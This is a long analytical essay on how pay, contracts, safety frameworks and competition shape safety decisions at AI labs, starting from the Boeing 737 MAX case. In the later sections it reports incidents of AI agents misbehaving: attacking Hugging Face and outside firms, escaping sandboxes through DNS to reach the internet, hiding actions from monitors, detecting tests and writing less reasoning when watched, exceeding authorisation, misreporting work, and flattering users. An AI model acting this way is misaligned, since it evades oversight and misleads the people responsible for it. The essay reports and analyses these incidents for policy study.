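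Kroll and colleagues attribute much of what went wrong to business pressure, which they say led Boeing to suppress many safety activities for the new system. Boeing argued to regulators that the system's successful use in a military tanker, the KC-46, was sufficient evidence of its safety. The MAX version worked differently in important ways that pilots didn't know about.

The fullest account of the Boeing 737 MAX's development is a September 2020 report by the Democratic majority on the US House transport committee. It concluded that competition with Airbus had led Boeing to cut costs, protect the schedule and avoid slowing the production line. Boeing had also agreed in a contract to give Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if pilots needed simulator training before flying the MAX, which gave Boeing a financial reason to present MCAS, the plane's new flight-control software,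 as a minor addition.

The committee also obtained a 2016 internal survey of Boeing employees who checked the company's work on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the regulator that had to approve the aircraft. Of those who replied, 39% perceived undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. The survey wasn't limited to the MAX, and there is no comparable figure for a manufacturer that avoided such accidents.

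Important warnings didn't reach the FAA. The committee found that Boeing hadn't told the agency that one of its test pilots, in a simulator in 2012, took more than ten seconds to respond to an unexpected activation of MCAS and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would react within four seconds.

The dates are clearer for a different fault. In August 2017, Boeing engineers discovered that an alert meant to warn pilots of conflicting sensor readings didn't work on most MAX aircraft. Boeing planned to fix it in a later software update and didn't tell the FAA until after the first crash, more than a year after the discovery. It explained the problem publicly in May 2019, after press reports.

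Boeing replied that its 2017 review had found that the missing alert didn't affect safety, and that senior leaders hadn't known about the fault until after the first crash. If that is true, the leaders didn't order anyone to hide it, but they also went over a year without hearing about a known fault in a new aircraft. The dates alone don't show whether engineers judged the fault minor in good faith or had learned not to report such problems to senior leaders.

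The US Department of Justice placed the blame more narrowly than the committee did. In a January 2021 settlement, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS, and agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion, most of it compensation to airlines. The department said that the misconduct was not widespread and that senior management had not facilitated it. Prosecutors charged only one of the two pilots, and a jury later acquitted him. Boeing said that it had made mistakes, cooperated with the committee and since strengthened its safety culture. But in February 2024, an expert panel required by Congress found a disconnect between senior managers and other employees on safety.

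Boeing needed a regulator's approval to sell the aircraft, so investigators could later compare what the company knew with what it had told the regulator. Many decisions at AI labs leave no comparable record of what the company told a regulator. Even in Boeing's case, the public might never have learned about the broken alert without a crash, because the company had already scheduled the repair.

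## What AI companies pay for and promise in writing

Boeing's contract with Southwest set a financial cost for delay, but AI labs mostly reward their staff with shares. A faster release can raise the value of those shares, and so can a good safety record. Whether shares encourage care therefore depends on what investors notice and on the conditions the company attaches to them.

### Shares, salaries and stock market listings

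Anthropic's pay is the best documented because the company had to publish a prospectus before selling shares to the public. It submitted a confidential draft on 1 June 2026, and OpenAI announced its own filing within ten days, according to Hindustan Times' *How the Clash Between Money and Safety Created a Monumental Crisis*. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November. The technology commentator Parekh (2026), in *AI*, puts OpenAI's listing in 2027.

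Anthropic sold shares in its IPO at $83 each, which valued the company at about $1.5 trillion including employees' options and restricted shares, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. The shares closed their first day of trading at just over $97, Stan (2026) reported in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*.

Besides options, Anthropic grants restricted stock units. Each is a promise of one share, which the employee receives once they have met certain conditions and the unit vests. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports that Dario Amodei, the chief executive, received 1,717,000 units in June 2025, when his salary rose to $700,000 a year. They vest in stages, but only after the paperwork for the listing takes effect. The table shows the whole grant's pre-tax value at different share prices.

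| Occasion | Share price | Value of the grant | Years of salary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grant, June 2025 (accounting value) | about $5.39 | $9.3 million | 13 |
| End of 2025 | $17.66 | $30.3 million | 43 |
| Employee share sale, April 2026 | $25.91 | $44.5 million | 64 |
| Listing price, November 2026 | $83 | $142.5 million | 204 |
| Close of the first day | about $97 | $166.5 million | 238 |

The rise on the first day alone added about $24 million, or 34 years of salary. An incident that cut the price by 10% from $83 would cost him 20 years of salary. That gives him a strong reason to prevent such an incident, but also a reason to keep it quiet if it happens.

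The grant is small compared with what Amodei already owned. Mint's *Meet the five Anthropic co-founders who own more shares than CEO* puts his holding at about 240.6 million shares, worth $20 billion at the listing price. Each of the seven founders planned to sell 3,378,378 shares in the offering, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*, which would bring each of them $280 million at $83 a share. They have pledged to give away 80% of their shares, though IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires* notes that they can revoke the pledge. A founder who intends to give most of the money away may care less about the share price, or may want it high in order to give more.

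Other staff also stand to gain a lot from the share price. On 30 June 2026, according to IBTimes UK, outstanding options were worth $98.2 billion more than it would cost to exercise them. The prospectus doesn't show who holds them, but the average exercise price was $2.89, far below the $17.66 at which Anthropic granted options to its finance chief in February, so most of the gains probably belong to people who joined early. The company grew from about 940 employees at the end of 2024 to 5,300 by September 2026, so many of the people who now run its tests and read its logs may have much less money tied to the share price than their managers do.

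Before the listing, staff could sell shares only when the company arranged a sale. In 2025, Anthropic offered to buy up to 20% of the shares of anyone who had worked there for at least two years, up to $2 million per person, according to The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month*. In April 2026, selected holders sold about 180 million shares for $4.66 billion.

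Since Anthropic's listing, insiders have had to follow a published timetable for selling their shares. Eligible staff could sell 10% of their holdings on the first trading day, and can sell a further 35% after the company reports its results for 2026. Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry* reports that holders could sell about 1.6 billion shares within 76 days, and that most later releases follow quarterly results. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) says founders and other large holders may have to wait up to a year.

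The disclosure models predict that people are most likely to hide bad news when they are about to sell, and under this timetable everyone knows when that will be. Securities law creates an opposing incentive, because employees generally may not trade on important facts that the company hasn't published. An engineer who knows of a serious hidden incident may therefore be unable to sell lawfully until it becomes public.

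OpenAI also pays largely in shares. In late 2025, the *Wall Street Journal* put its stock-based pay at an average of about $1.5 million per employee. The newspaper also reported that OpenAI had stopped making new staff wait six months for their first shares to vest, so that they could take risks without fearing dismissal before they had any. The change also protects new staff who report problems, although OpenAI seems to have intended it to encourage bolder projects.

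Competition for researchers has also led AI companies to pay them to stay. In August 2025, *The Verge* reported that OpenAI would pay many researchers and engineers special bonuses over two years, some worth millions of dollars. Meta was then trying to hire them away. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said Meta was offering signing bonuses of $100 million, which Meta disputed. Retention bonuses make it expensive to resign in protest, even though they don't reward speed.

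At Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, which SpaceX now owns, shares are a reward less directly tied to AI work. The share price also depends on advertising or rockets, so one careless model launch should affect it less.

Money isn't the only thing that motivates employees at AI companies. Drake Thomas, who works on safety at Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that he would give up his equity "in a heartbeat" for a 1% better chance of surviving advanced AI, according to Hindustan Times. Writing this didn't require him to give anything up, but at least one OpenAI researcher had already put most of his family's wealth at risk for the right to speak.

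### Pay tied to safety

In Holmström and Milgrom's terms, shares raise the reward for whatever investors can see. A company could offset this by paying directly for careful work, but the reported conditions on Anthropic's executive awards concern only continued employment and the company's stock market listing, not safety. A second Financial Express article on the prospectus gives the same two conditions for the 1,862,140 units that the finance chief received in 2026.

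Anthropic has instead tried to ensure that some of the people who oversee it don't gain from a rising share price. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a Long-Term Benefit Trust of "financially disinterested" trustees, who can elect a majority of the board. The trust's chair receives a fixed annual fee. But directors from outside the company will receive $325,000 a year in shares and $100,000 in cash, so about three quarters of their basic pay will depend on the share price. The founders also hold 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. Mowshowitz concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

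Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, has tied executive pay to cybersecurity rather than AI safety. After hackers broke into government email accounts that Microsoft hosted, its president, Brad Smith, told a congressional committee in June 2024 that one third of the individual-performance part of senior executives' bonuses would depend on cybersecurity.

The weight has little effect on executives' total pay, because bonuses are a small part of it. In the year to June 2024, the chief executive, Satya Nadella, earned $79.1 million, mostly in shares. His cash bonus was $5.2 million, after he asked the board to reduce it from about $10.7 million because of the security failures. Even if individual performance had decided the whole of the original bonus, a third of it would have been about $3.6 million, or 4% of what he would have earned. Individual performance decides only part of the bonus,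 so the new formula would have put less than that at risk, compared with the roughly $5.5 million he gave up at his own request.

Even a small weight on security in executive pay might draw attention to it, since executives whose boards grade them on security have to discuss it every year. But they could score well by completing security projects that do little to prevent future attacks.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

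On 17 May 2024, Kelsey Piper of the news site Vox reported that OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company. If they refused, they could lose their vested equity, which was pay for work they had already done. The agreement also forbade them to mention that it existed. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had left that spring, refused to sign, although he believed refusing would cost him about 85% of his family's wealth.

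The next day, Altman wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would, that the provision should not have been in any document, and that he hadn't known about it. On 22 May, Vox published company documents from April 2023 that bore his signature and gave OpenAI broad power to cancel equity. A day later, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity, and released them from the promise unless it bound both sides. In June, after further criticism, it gave former employees the same access to share sales as current employees.

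Altman's signature shows that he had approved the documents, but not that he had read the clause. The more charitable reading is that he didn't know how his company treated people who might criticise it. A journalist's reporting led OpenAI to change terms it had used for years, within a week of the first article.

OpenAI never carried out its threat to cancel former employees' shares, but the threat may still have kept people silent. A former employee who stays silent to protect her shares gives the company no reason to cancel them. The threat also becomes more effective as the share price rises, because she has more to lose by speaking.

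OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy now protects staff who report problems. Anthropic went further in its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy (version 2.2, May 2025). *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* reports that Anthropic promised not to impose non-disparagement terms that could discourage current or former staff from publicly raising safety concerns about the company. Anthropic also promised an anonymous reporting channel, protection from retaliation, and a route to the board for complaints about the executive in charge of the policy. The promise on non-disparagement terms covers safety concerns, so it would not obviously protect someone who criticised the company's sales methods, for example.

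xAI's framework promises to protect staff who report that the company is breaking it, including those who warn government agencies of imminent threats to the public. Google DeepMind's commits the company to much less on this point.

Meta's conduct seems to conflict with its whistleblowing policy. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) rates the quality of the policy as reasonable, but criticises the company for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and suppressing dissent in other ways. In March 2025, Meta obtained an emergency arbitration order that stopped Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former policy director, from promoting a critical memoir. Her complaints were mostly not about AI, but an AI researcher at Meta could reasonably infer from her case that publicly criticising the company risks legal action.

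### Safeguards that depend on rivals

Several safety frameworks also let an AI company relax its safeguards, or judge its own model more leniently, because of what a competitor does.

| Document | Role of competitors |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | OpenAI may lower its requirements if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards |
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 2.2, May 2025 | Anthropic may lower required safeguards if a rival has the same dangerous capability without them, because its own model would then add little risk |
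| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 3.0, February 2026 | Anthropic no longer promises to pause on its own |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework 3.0 | The company may consider how much risk its model adds relative to competitors' models |
| Meta, Frontier AI Framework | The strictest threshold applies only if a model "would uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario |

Before OpenAI can use its clause, it must rigorously confirm that the rival has acted, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and announce the change publicly. It must also keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's. OpenAI reasons that one company's safeguards prevent much less harm once a dangerous capability is freely available elsewhere. For example, refusing to give a criminal instructions achieves little if the criminal can get them from another lab's model.

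That argument is strongest for misuse by customers and weak for accidents. If OpenAI's own agents escape during a test, a rival's looser safeguards don't reduce the damage. The argument is also incomplete, because two unsafe models can do more harm than one, for example if they have different weaknesses or reach different people.

Anthropic's change in February 2026 was larger. Earlier versions committed the company to pause training if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place. *Semafor* reported that version 3.0 drops that commitment when Anthropic lacks a significant lead over its competitors. The company argued that if a careful developer stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* that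 promising to stop alone made little sense while competitors were "blazing ahead".

Race models partly support this argument. In Polborn's model, one player's restraint makes nobody safer, but in Gan's it still lowers the risk of catastrophe. However, the three labs in Gan's model are equally careful, while Anthropic's argument depends on its rivals being less careful than it is. A company that only wanted to protect its revenue could make the same argument, so the argument isn't evidence of Anthropic's motive.

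*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* reports other researchers' concern that the clauses could also weaken safeguards across the industry. If each lab measures itself against the others, one lab's lower standard becomes everyone's new baseline. OpenAI's requirement to stay stricter than the rival slows this decline but doesn't stop it, because being slightly stricter is enough to meet the requirement. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has replied that fixed thresholds could put a careful company at a disadvantage if others go ahead with weaker safeguards.

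Conditional promises can also lead companies to strengthen their safeguards. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms restrain each other because each slows down when the other does. For that to work, a framework would also have to commit a company to tighten its safeguards or slow down when rivals do, but the clauses in the table only provide for loosening them. Anthropic and OpenAI both said in June 2026 that they supported the option of a coordinated slowdown. The Future of Life Institute observes that such statements depend on several companies in several countries stopping together on terms they can verify, and that no company has committed to moving first.

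In a letter on the day of the listing, Amodei went beyond the written policy, writing that Anthropic would take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems were safe and would not bend to business or political pressure. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus, published three weeks earlier, as stating that Anthropic will not slow its progress alone and would lose to rivals if it didn't automate its own research. The letter and the prospectus are compatible unless a rival pulls ahead while Anthropic still lacks confidence that its systems are safe.

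Anthropic's contracts affect how long it could afford to delay new models. According to The Tech Portal, it has committed to about $895 billion in purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, with $69.8 billion due within twelve months. Its third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, or $68 billion at an annual rate. It also had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments in September, and the offering raised about $79 billion more. A delay of several months would therefore hardly threaten its survival, which supports Amodei's claim that the listing makes restraint easier. A pause of several years would be much harder to afford, because the payments would continue even without a new model to sell.

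### How outsiders grade these documents

SaferAI, a non-profit that rates AI companies' risk management, first published *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* in December 2025. Its researchers scored the frameworks of twelve companies on 65 weighted criteria, mostly adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Two researchers gave the first scores, from 0% for no mention to 100% for an exemplary commitment, and two others reviewed them. Vague wording such as "we may consider" scored lower than a firm promise.

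The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stronger control of advanced AI, looks at more than companies' frameworks. For its summer 2026 index, it collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June, including test results, safety incidents, military contracts and survey answers. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in six areas, and the institute averaged their grades.

| Lab | SaferAI: overall | SaferAI: risk governance | Index: overall | Index: governance and accountability |
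|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 49% | C+ | B |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% | C | C |
| Meta | 21% | 15% | D+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 12% | C | C- |
| xAI | 16% | 16% | F | F |

The percentages are low partly because the standard is demanding. SaferAI describes its criteria as an aspiration. The median score was 18%, and even a company that copied the best existing commitment on every point would score 54%.

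The companies scored especially badly on safety culture. Eight of the twelve scored 10% or lower for "risk culture", meaning commitments to make staff alert to danger in their daily work. Nvidia led with 75%, and Anthropic and xAI each received 50%. For "speak-up culture", Anthropic and G42, a technology group from the United Arab Emirates, scored 90%, Microsoft and xAI 75%, and OpenAI 25%. The study also puts eight companies at 10% or lower here, which can't be right, because these five of the twelve scored higher. SaferAI discloses that it helped to write G42's framework.

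The main objection to these scores, which the study itself acknowledges, is that they measure what companies write rather than what they do. A company that behaves well but writes little could therefore score lower than one that promises much and does little. OpenAI's 25% doesn't count its separate policy for raising concerns, because SaferAI assessed only frameworks. xAI's 75% reflects a written promise, and xAI has broken others. Its framework committed it to publishing evaluation results, but it released Grok 4 without a system card.

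Written policies are still worth grading, because outsiders can't hold a company to a promise it never made. Comparing versions also shows when promises weaken. In August 2025, xAI replaced "would" with "may" in several places and dropped a commitment to let outside experts test its safeguards. Google DeepMind removed the names of the internal councils that reviewed its safety decisions. Neither company clearly justified the changes, whereas Anthropic explained at length why it weakened its own commitments. Changes in wording don't prove that a company's practices changed, however. Lawyers may have become more cautious because California can fine a company up to $1 million for violating its own framework, which makes vague promises safer to publish than firm ones.

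The objection applies less to the index because its experts also consider what companies have done, including how they have treated whistleblowers. That is probably one reason xAI does much worse in it. But this breadth makes the grades harder to interpret. The experts choose their own weights, the institute keeps their individual grades confidential, and a grade for governance combines a company's legal structure with its treatment of whistleblowers.

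Its evidence also ends a month before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, so neither set of scores can show whether companies with better documents took more care that summer or told the public sooner.

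## Testing time, releases and pauses

A lab chooses between speed and care when it moves a launch date or stops a training run, and outsiders can often identify the day it did so. The choices that became public in 2024 and 2025 mostly favoured speed. In 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each gave up some speed, though usually after something had gone wrong.

### Shorter tests in 2024 and 2025

OpenAI launched GPT-4o on 13 May 2024. Two months later, the *Washington Post* reported that the company had compressed its tests for catastrophic risks into one week to meet that date, and had invited staff to a launch party before the tests began. One insider told the newspaper, "We basically failed at the process." OpenAI replied that it hadn't cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. An employee familiar with the tests said a week had been enough to complete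 them, but that this wasn't the best way to do them.

In April 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI now gave staff and outside testers only days to examine new models. Some had less than a week to test its o3 model, whereas testers had spent six months on GPT-4 before its release in 2023. One person who had tested GPT-4 said that some of its dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing. OpenAI said that automation had made its tests more efficient and that it still tested thoroughly for catastrophic risks.

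That answer may be partly right. A computer can put a fixed list of questions to a model overnight, so automation can save a lot of time without making the testing less careful. But to fit six months of testing into one week, automation would have to make testers 26 times as fast at everything, including the open-ended probing that revealed surprises late in GPT-4's testing. Both newspapers relied largely on anonymous sources, and nobody knows what longer tests of GPT-4o or o3 would have found.

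Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and published the model card, its version of a system card, 22 days later, on 16 April. Google said that the release was experimental, that it had already tested the model for safety, and that it planned to publish the documentation when the model became generally available. If Google had already done the testing, the public used the model for three weeks without seeing the results, but Google didn't necessarily test it any less.

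### The pauses of 2026

Several of the 2026 pauses affected reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives a reward signal when it succeeds. During this stage, models now practise with code and other tools, so they can do damage before they are released.

| Company and date | What it stopped | For how long | What continued | Before or after an incident |
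|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July–August | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks; the largest run waited until 28 August | Smaller training runs and evaluations, under stricter controls | After its agents attacked Hugging Face |
| OpenAI, from 7 August | Parts of the development and release of GPT-6 Astra | Release began on 3 September | Work that met stricter security rules | Before any known incident involving Astra |
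| Anthropic, August | Outside tests of hacking ability and higher-risk training environments | Several weeks | Lower-risk training | After its models broke into outside companies |
| OpenAI, September | All training, evaluation and tool use of its most capable models | 6 to 11 days | Work on less capable models | After an agent reached the internet |
| OpenAI, late September | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Permanently; GPT-6.2 followed on 17 November | Sale of existing models | Before release, after internal tests |

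After the July attack, OpenAI first stopped its most advanced models from running code or using internet tools on its research computers. It soon restored a restricted way of running code, then decided case by case what else could resume. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, announced the two-week training pause and described the largest run as "planned". Two weeks later, OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it had "restarted" that run, so it isn't clear whether the company interrupted the work or only postponed it.

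The August post also gives a figure for the computing power a safety measure uses, which labs rarely do. Before the attack, OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest and did not monitor some models that were using tools. It now requires monitoring of all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor. OpenAI estimates that this takes computing power equal to about 20% of what the monitored models use. If its supply of computing power is fixed, the models have about a sixth less to use.

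OpenAI acted more preventively with Astra, slowing its release because of what the model might be able to do, although the attack by other models less than a month earlier had made the danger hard to ignore. On 7 August, OpenAI said it couldn't rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in the company's safety framework, at which a model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without human help. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggests that this may be the first time a frontier lab has committed to slowing one of its own models for this reason. OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September and began releasing Astra two days later, with tighter limits on its most advanced hacking abilities.

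Anthropic announced its own pauses on 31 August, in a post on improving its alignment and security work. In mid-September, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said his company had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns, but implied that the industry didn't need a general slowdown. Without the original launch date, outsiders can't judge how long Meta waited or what it lost by waiting.

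OpenAI's September pause began with an agent that had to identify a person from clues by searching a stored copy of the web. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that on 20 September the agent found that DNS, the system that looks up web addresses, could still reach the live internet. It used DNS to send questions to a public chatbot, including four about how to get fuller access to the web. The run didn't stop automatically as it should have, and staff stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert. Under the rules OpenAI had published in August, staff should pause a model if they can't show within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false, so if this alert had top priority, they took five times as long as they should have.

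OpenAI permanently stopped training that model and, by 25 September, had extended the pause to its other most capable models. Condon (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that the announcement came hours after OpenAI disclosed that agents had acted in unexpected ways on US government websites. OpenAI attributed the pause to the gap in its DNS controls, though public pressure over the government websites may have affected the timing.

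Training resumed on 1 October. ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* says the pause lasted 11 days, which is right only if the count starts with the pause of the single run on 20 September. If the wider pause began on the day OpenAI announced it, it lasted six days. OpenAI announced the restart on 23 October, 22 days after training resumed.

Even in this short pause, OpenAI found previously unknown flaws by setting teams of agents to attack its defences. The agents used the flaws to escape their restricted environments and reach the internet. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) adds that METR and Redwood Research, another safety research group, had found further weaknesses in a separate review earlier in the year. One would have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring.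 OpenAI told the two groups that it had since repaired every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified the repairs.

OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because of its own test results. It had planned to launch the model in October, as part of what *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) calls a "breakneck" series of releases. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), OpenAI said the model wasn't good enough at staying within its authorisation or at telling users what work it had done. The replacement model arrived 17 to 47 days later than an October launch would have.

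Caution was partly in OpenAI's commercial interest here, since business customers don't want an agent that exceeds its instructions and misreports its work. OpenAI released the replacement two days before Anthropic's shares began trading, while OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. That timing is consistent with the companies competing for investors' attention, but it doesn't show that OpenAI rushed the tests.

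### When a model recognises the test

OpenAI spent the weeks before Astra's release strengthening its safeguards, and its own tests suggest this worked. In tests that tried to trick the models into giving forbidden hacking help, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also took the hardest tasks from the test behind the Hugging Face attack and planted decoys in the surrounding security systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, went after the decoys in 56% of simulated tests, while Astra never did.

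A model's good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence if the model can detect the test. According to 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (2026), safety testers found that Astra could detect about half the time that it was being tested. It also wrote down much less of its reasoning when it learned that someone was reading that reasoning. The testers told OpenAI that they couldn't determine whether the model was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway.

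OpenAI had other grounds for its decision, including new monitoring that can stop a released model during a task. Another month of the same tests would not have settled the matter, because a model that behaves well whenever it recognises a test could pass any number of them. The testers needed better methods more than extra time. A lab that releases the model before those methods exist still accepts a risk it can't measure.

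Labs can also test a model and misjudge the result. In September, OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman wrote that the July attack showed "we underestimated the real-world cyber capabilities of our AI models" (quoted in The Next Web's *Greg Brockman says OpenAI underestimated its own models’ cyber skills*).

The length of a testing period doesn't show how much work goes into it either. etnet (2026), a Hong Kong news service, reports that an OpenAI employee who works on agent safety described the months after the attack as "hell" for the safety team, and that he missed his sister's wedding. A lab can therefore postpone a launch and still overload its safety staff.

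### Release early, learn from use

Labs have a principled argument for releasing models before they fully understand them. OpenAI calls its version iterative deployment. A company releases a model, watches how people use it, and applies what it learns to the next one. Users try things no tester thought of. If each model is only slightly more capable than the last, its failures should be small enough to repair. Holding models back would make each later release a bigger jump and leave the company with less experience to prepare for it.

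OpenAI defended this approach in a March 2025 post that described progress towards AGI as continuous rather than a sudden leap. In *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"*, MIRI, a research institute that warns of human extinction from AI, disputes the premise that a developer can work out safety as it goes along. It argues that if superintelligence has a decent chance of causing extinction, developers should wait until they know how to prevent it, because extinction would leave no one to learn from the mistake.

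Miles Brundage, who led policy research at OpenAI until 2024, made the narrower objection that the post put the burden of proof on those urging caution, so that OpenAI would release a model unless someone had overwhelming evidence of immediate danger (Fortune, 2025). He also disputed the post's view that the caution around GPT-2, which OpenAI released in stages in 2019, came from the older belief in sudden leaps. Brundage, who had worked on that release, replied that publishing the model in stages and sharing the lessons was already iterative deployment.

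By autumn 2026, Brundage regretted having helped to spread the idea. The resignation of OpenAI's David Robinson prompted an exchange, reproduced by Mowshowitz, in which Brundage accepted that companies should learn from experience what they can't learn otherwise. But he objected to their releasing products with flaws they already know about, which he said "doesn't actually speed up learning but just speeds up shipping".

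In April 2025, OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o that flattered users and agreed with them too readily, and withdrew it within days. Some expert testers had felt before the release that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company trusted favourable results from a trial with users. OpenAI later said it had used its evaluations of problems such as deception more to track progress than to block launches. OpenAI learned from the release how serious the problem was, but it might have learned the same by following up the testers' doubts, without exposing the public.

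An OpenAI employee who posts as "roon" told Brundage that he shouldn't regret the idea of iterative deployment. Roon called it a "massive success" and said that if AI now proved too dangerous to scale much further, the industry would have learned that from deploying it. Brundage answered that people use "iterative deployment" to mean very different things. He said he didn't regret gaining some real-world experience, only "giving license to sloppiness".

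Roon's reply is less convincing for the incidents of 2026, because the attack on Hugging Face came from tests inside OpenAI, not from customers using a product. However, OpenAI's later tests suggest that the safeguards on its released products would have prevented the attack. If so, years of releases may have helped OpenAI protect its products, while its research systems lacked the same protection. That supports learning from use, but it also means a lab can't rely on customers to reveal dangers that arise before a model is released. Joshua Achiam, also of OpenAI, conceded in the same exchange that safety practices that had worked for 2025's models were no longer enough to prevent serious incidents.

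### Slowing down together

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement in which they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of AI development. They wanted this because each company was under intense pressure not to slow down alone, but they didn't ask for an immediate pause. On 12 September, Dario Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Hindustan Times reported that he, Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, each agreed that day that development needed to slow down.

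The labs kept competing. Days before the executives' statements, OpenAI researchers had celebrated their latest model's claimed solution to a famous mathematical problem. They had begun the experiment after seeing rumours that Anthropic had already solved the problem. Within two weeks of Altman's statement, OpenAI had released two more GPT-6 models. His statement alone had little visible effect on the company's release schedule. This doesn't prove that he was insincere, because a company can sincerely want everyone to slow down and still refuse to go first.

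Some sceptics suspected a financial motive, arguing that high computing costs gave OpenAI and Anthropic reasons unrelated to safety to postpone their stock market listings. OpenAI did then postpone its listing to 2027, but Anthropic went ahead in November, so this explanation fits OpenAI better. President Trump also suggested that there was more behind the executives' concerns, and said they were warning of "things that won't happen".

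A pause hurts a lab less if its rivals pause too, because its customers, investors and researchers then have no faster lab to move to. Both OpenAI and Anthropic held back some training in the summer of 2026, so their restraint isn't evidence of how much disadvantage either would accept if the other continued at full speed. No rival seems to have paused when OpenAI did in September, which makes that pause a better test, but it was very short.

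How much a lab loses by delaying also depends on what it delays and who is competing with it. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese labs are six to seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow the American labs so closely. They learn partly from American labs' released models. If the American labs all waited six months longer before each release, Chinese labs would lose about six months of new models to learn from, and the gap might barely change. But delaying a model's release wouldn't slow the growth of its capabilities inside the lab, where the attack on Hugging Face began. Pausing training addresses that danger but gives up more of the lead.

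Neither kind of pause is likely to hold for long if labs can't check on each other, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model. OpenAI took 22 days to announce its restart, which shows how little rivals may be able to see. On 12 September, Altman and Amodei had promised to admit outside evaluators and give them access like that of employees. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, which study or evaluate AI models. Apollo will have a team of six inside the company for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information from the reports, but not findings merely because they are unfavourable. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* welcomes the agreements but judges that they fall short of Altman's promise.

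Later that month, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that labs agree not to push models past a set score until they could understand and monitor them well enough. The score would be based on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text, where lower is better. Under30CEO's *AI Development Speed Limits* (2026) gives OpenAI's figures as about 0.91 for GPT-4 and less than 0.8 for its latest models. Perplexity as usually defined can't fall below 1, so these figures must be on another scale, and rivals would have to use the same one. Pachocki concedes that better reasoning methods can make a model more capable without changing its score, so a lab could respect the limit and still advance quickly. He didn't name a first threshold, and no lab has made a binding agreement.

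In a second essay, Amodei called a general pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might reach powerful AI first, but promised that Anthropic would stop if it could no longer build AI safely. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei doesn't explain how he would know when that point had come. Astra's testers had already told OpenAI that they couldn't say whether its model was safe, and a promise to stop when building becomes unsafe leaves open what a lab should do when testers can't tell.

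## One faulty test, four companies

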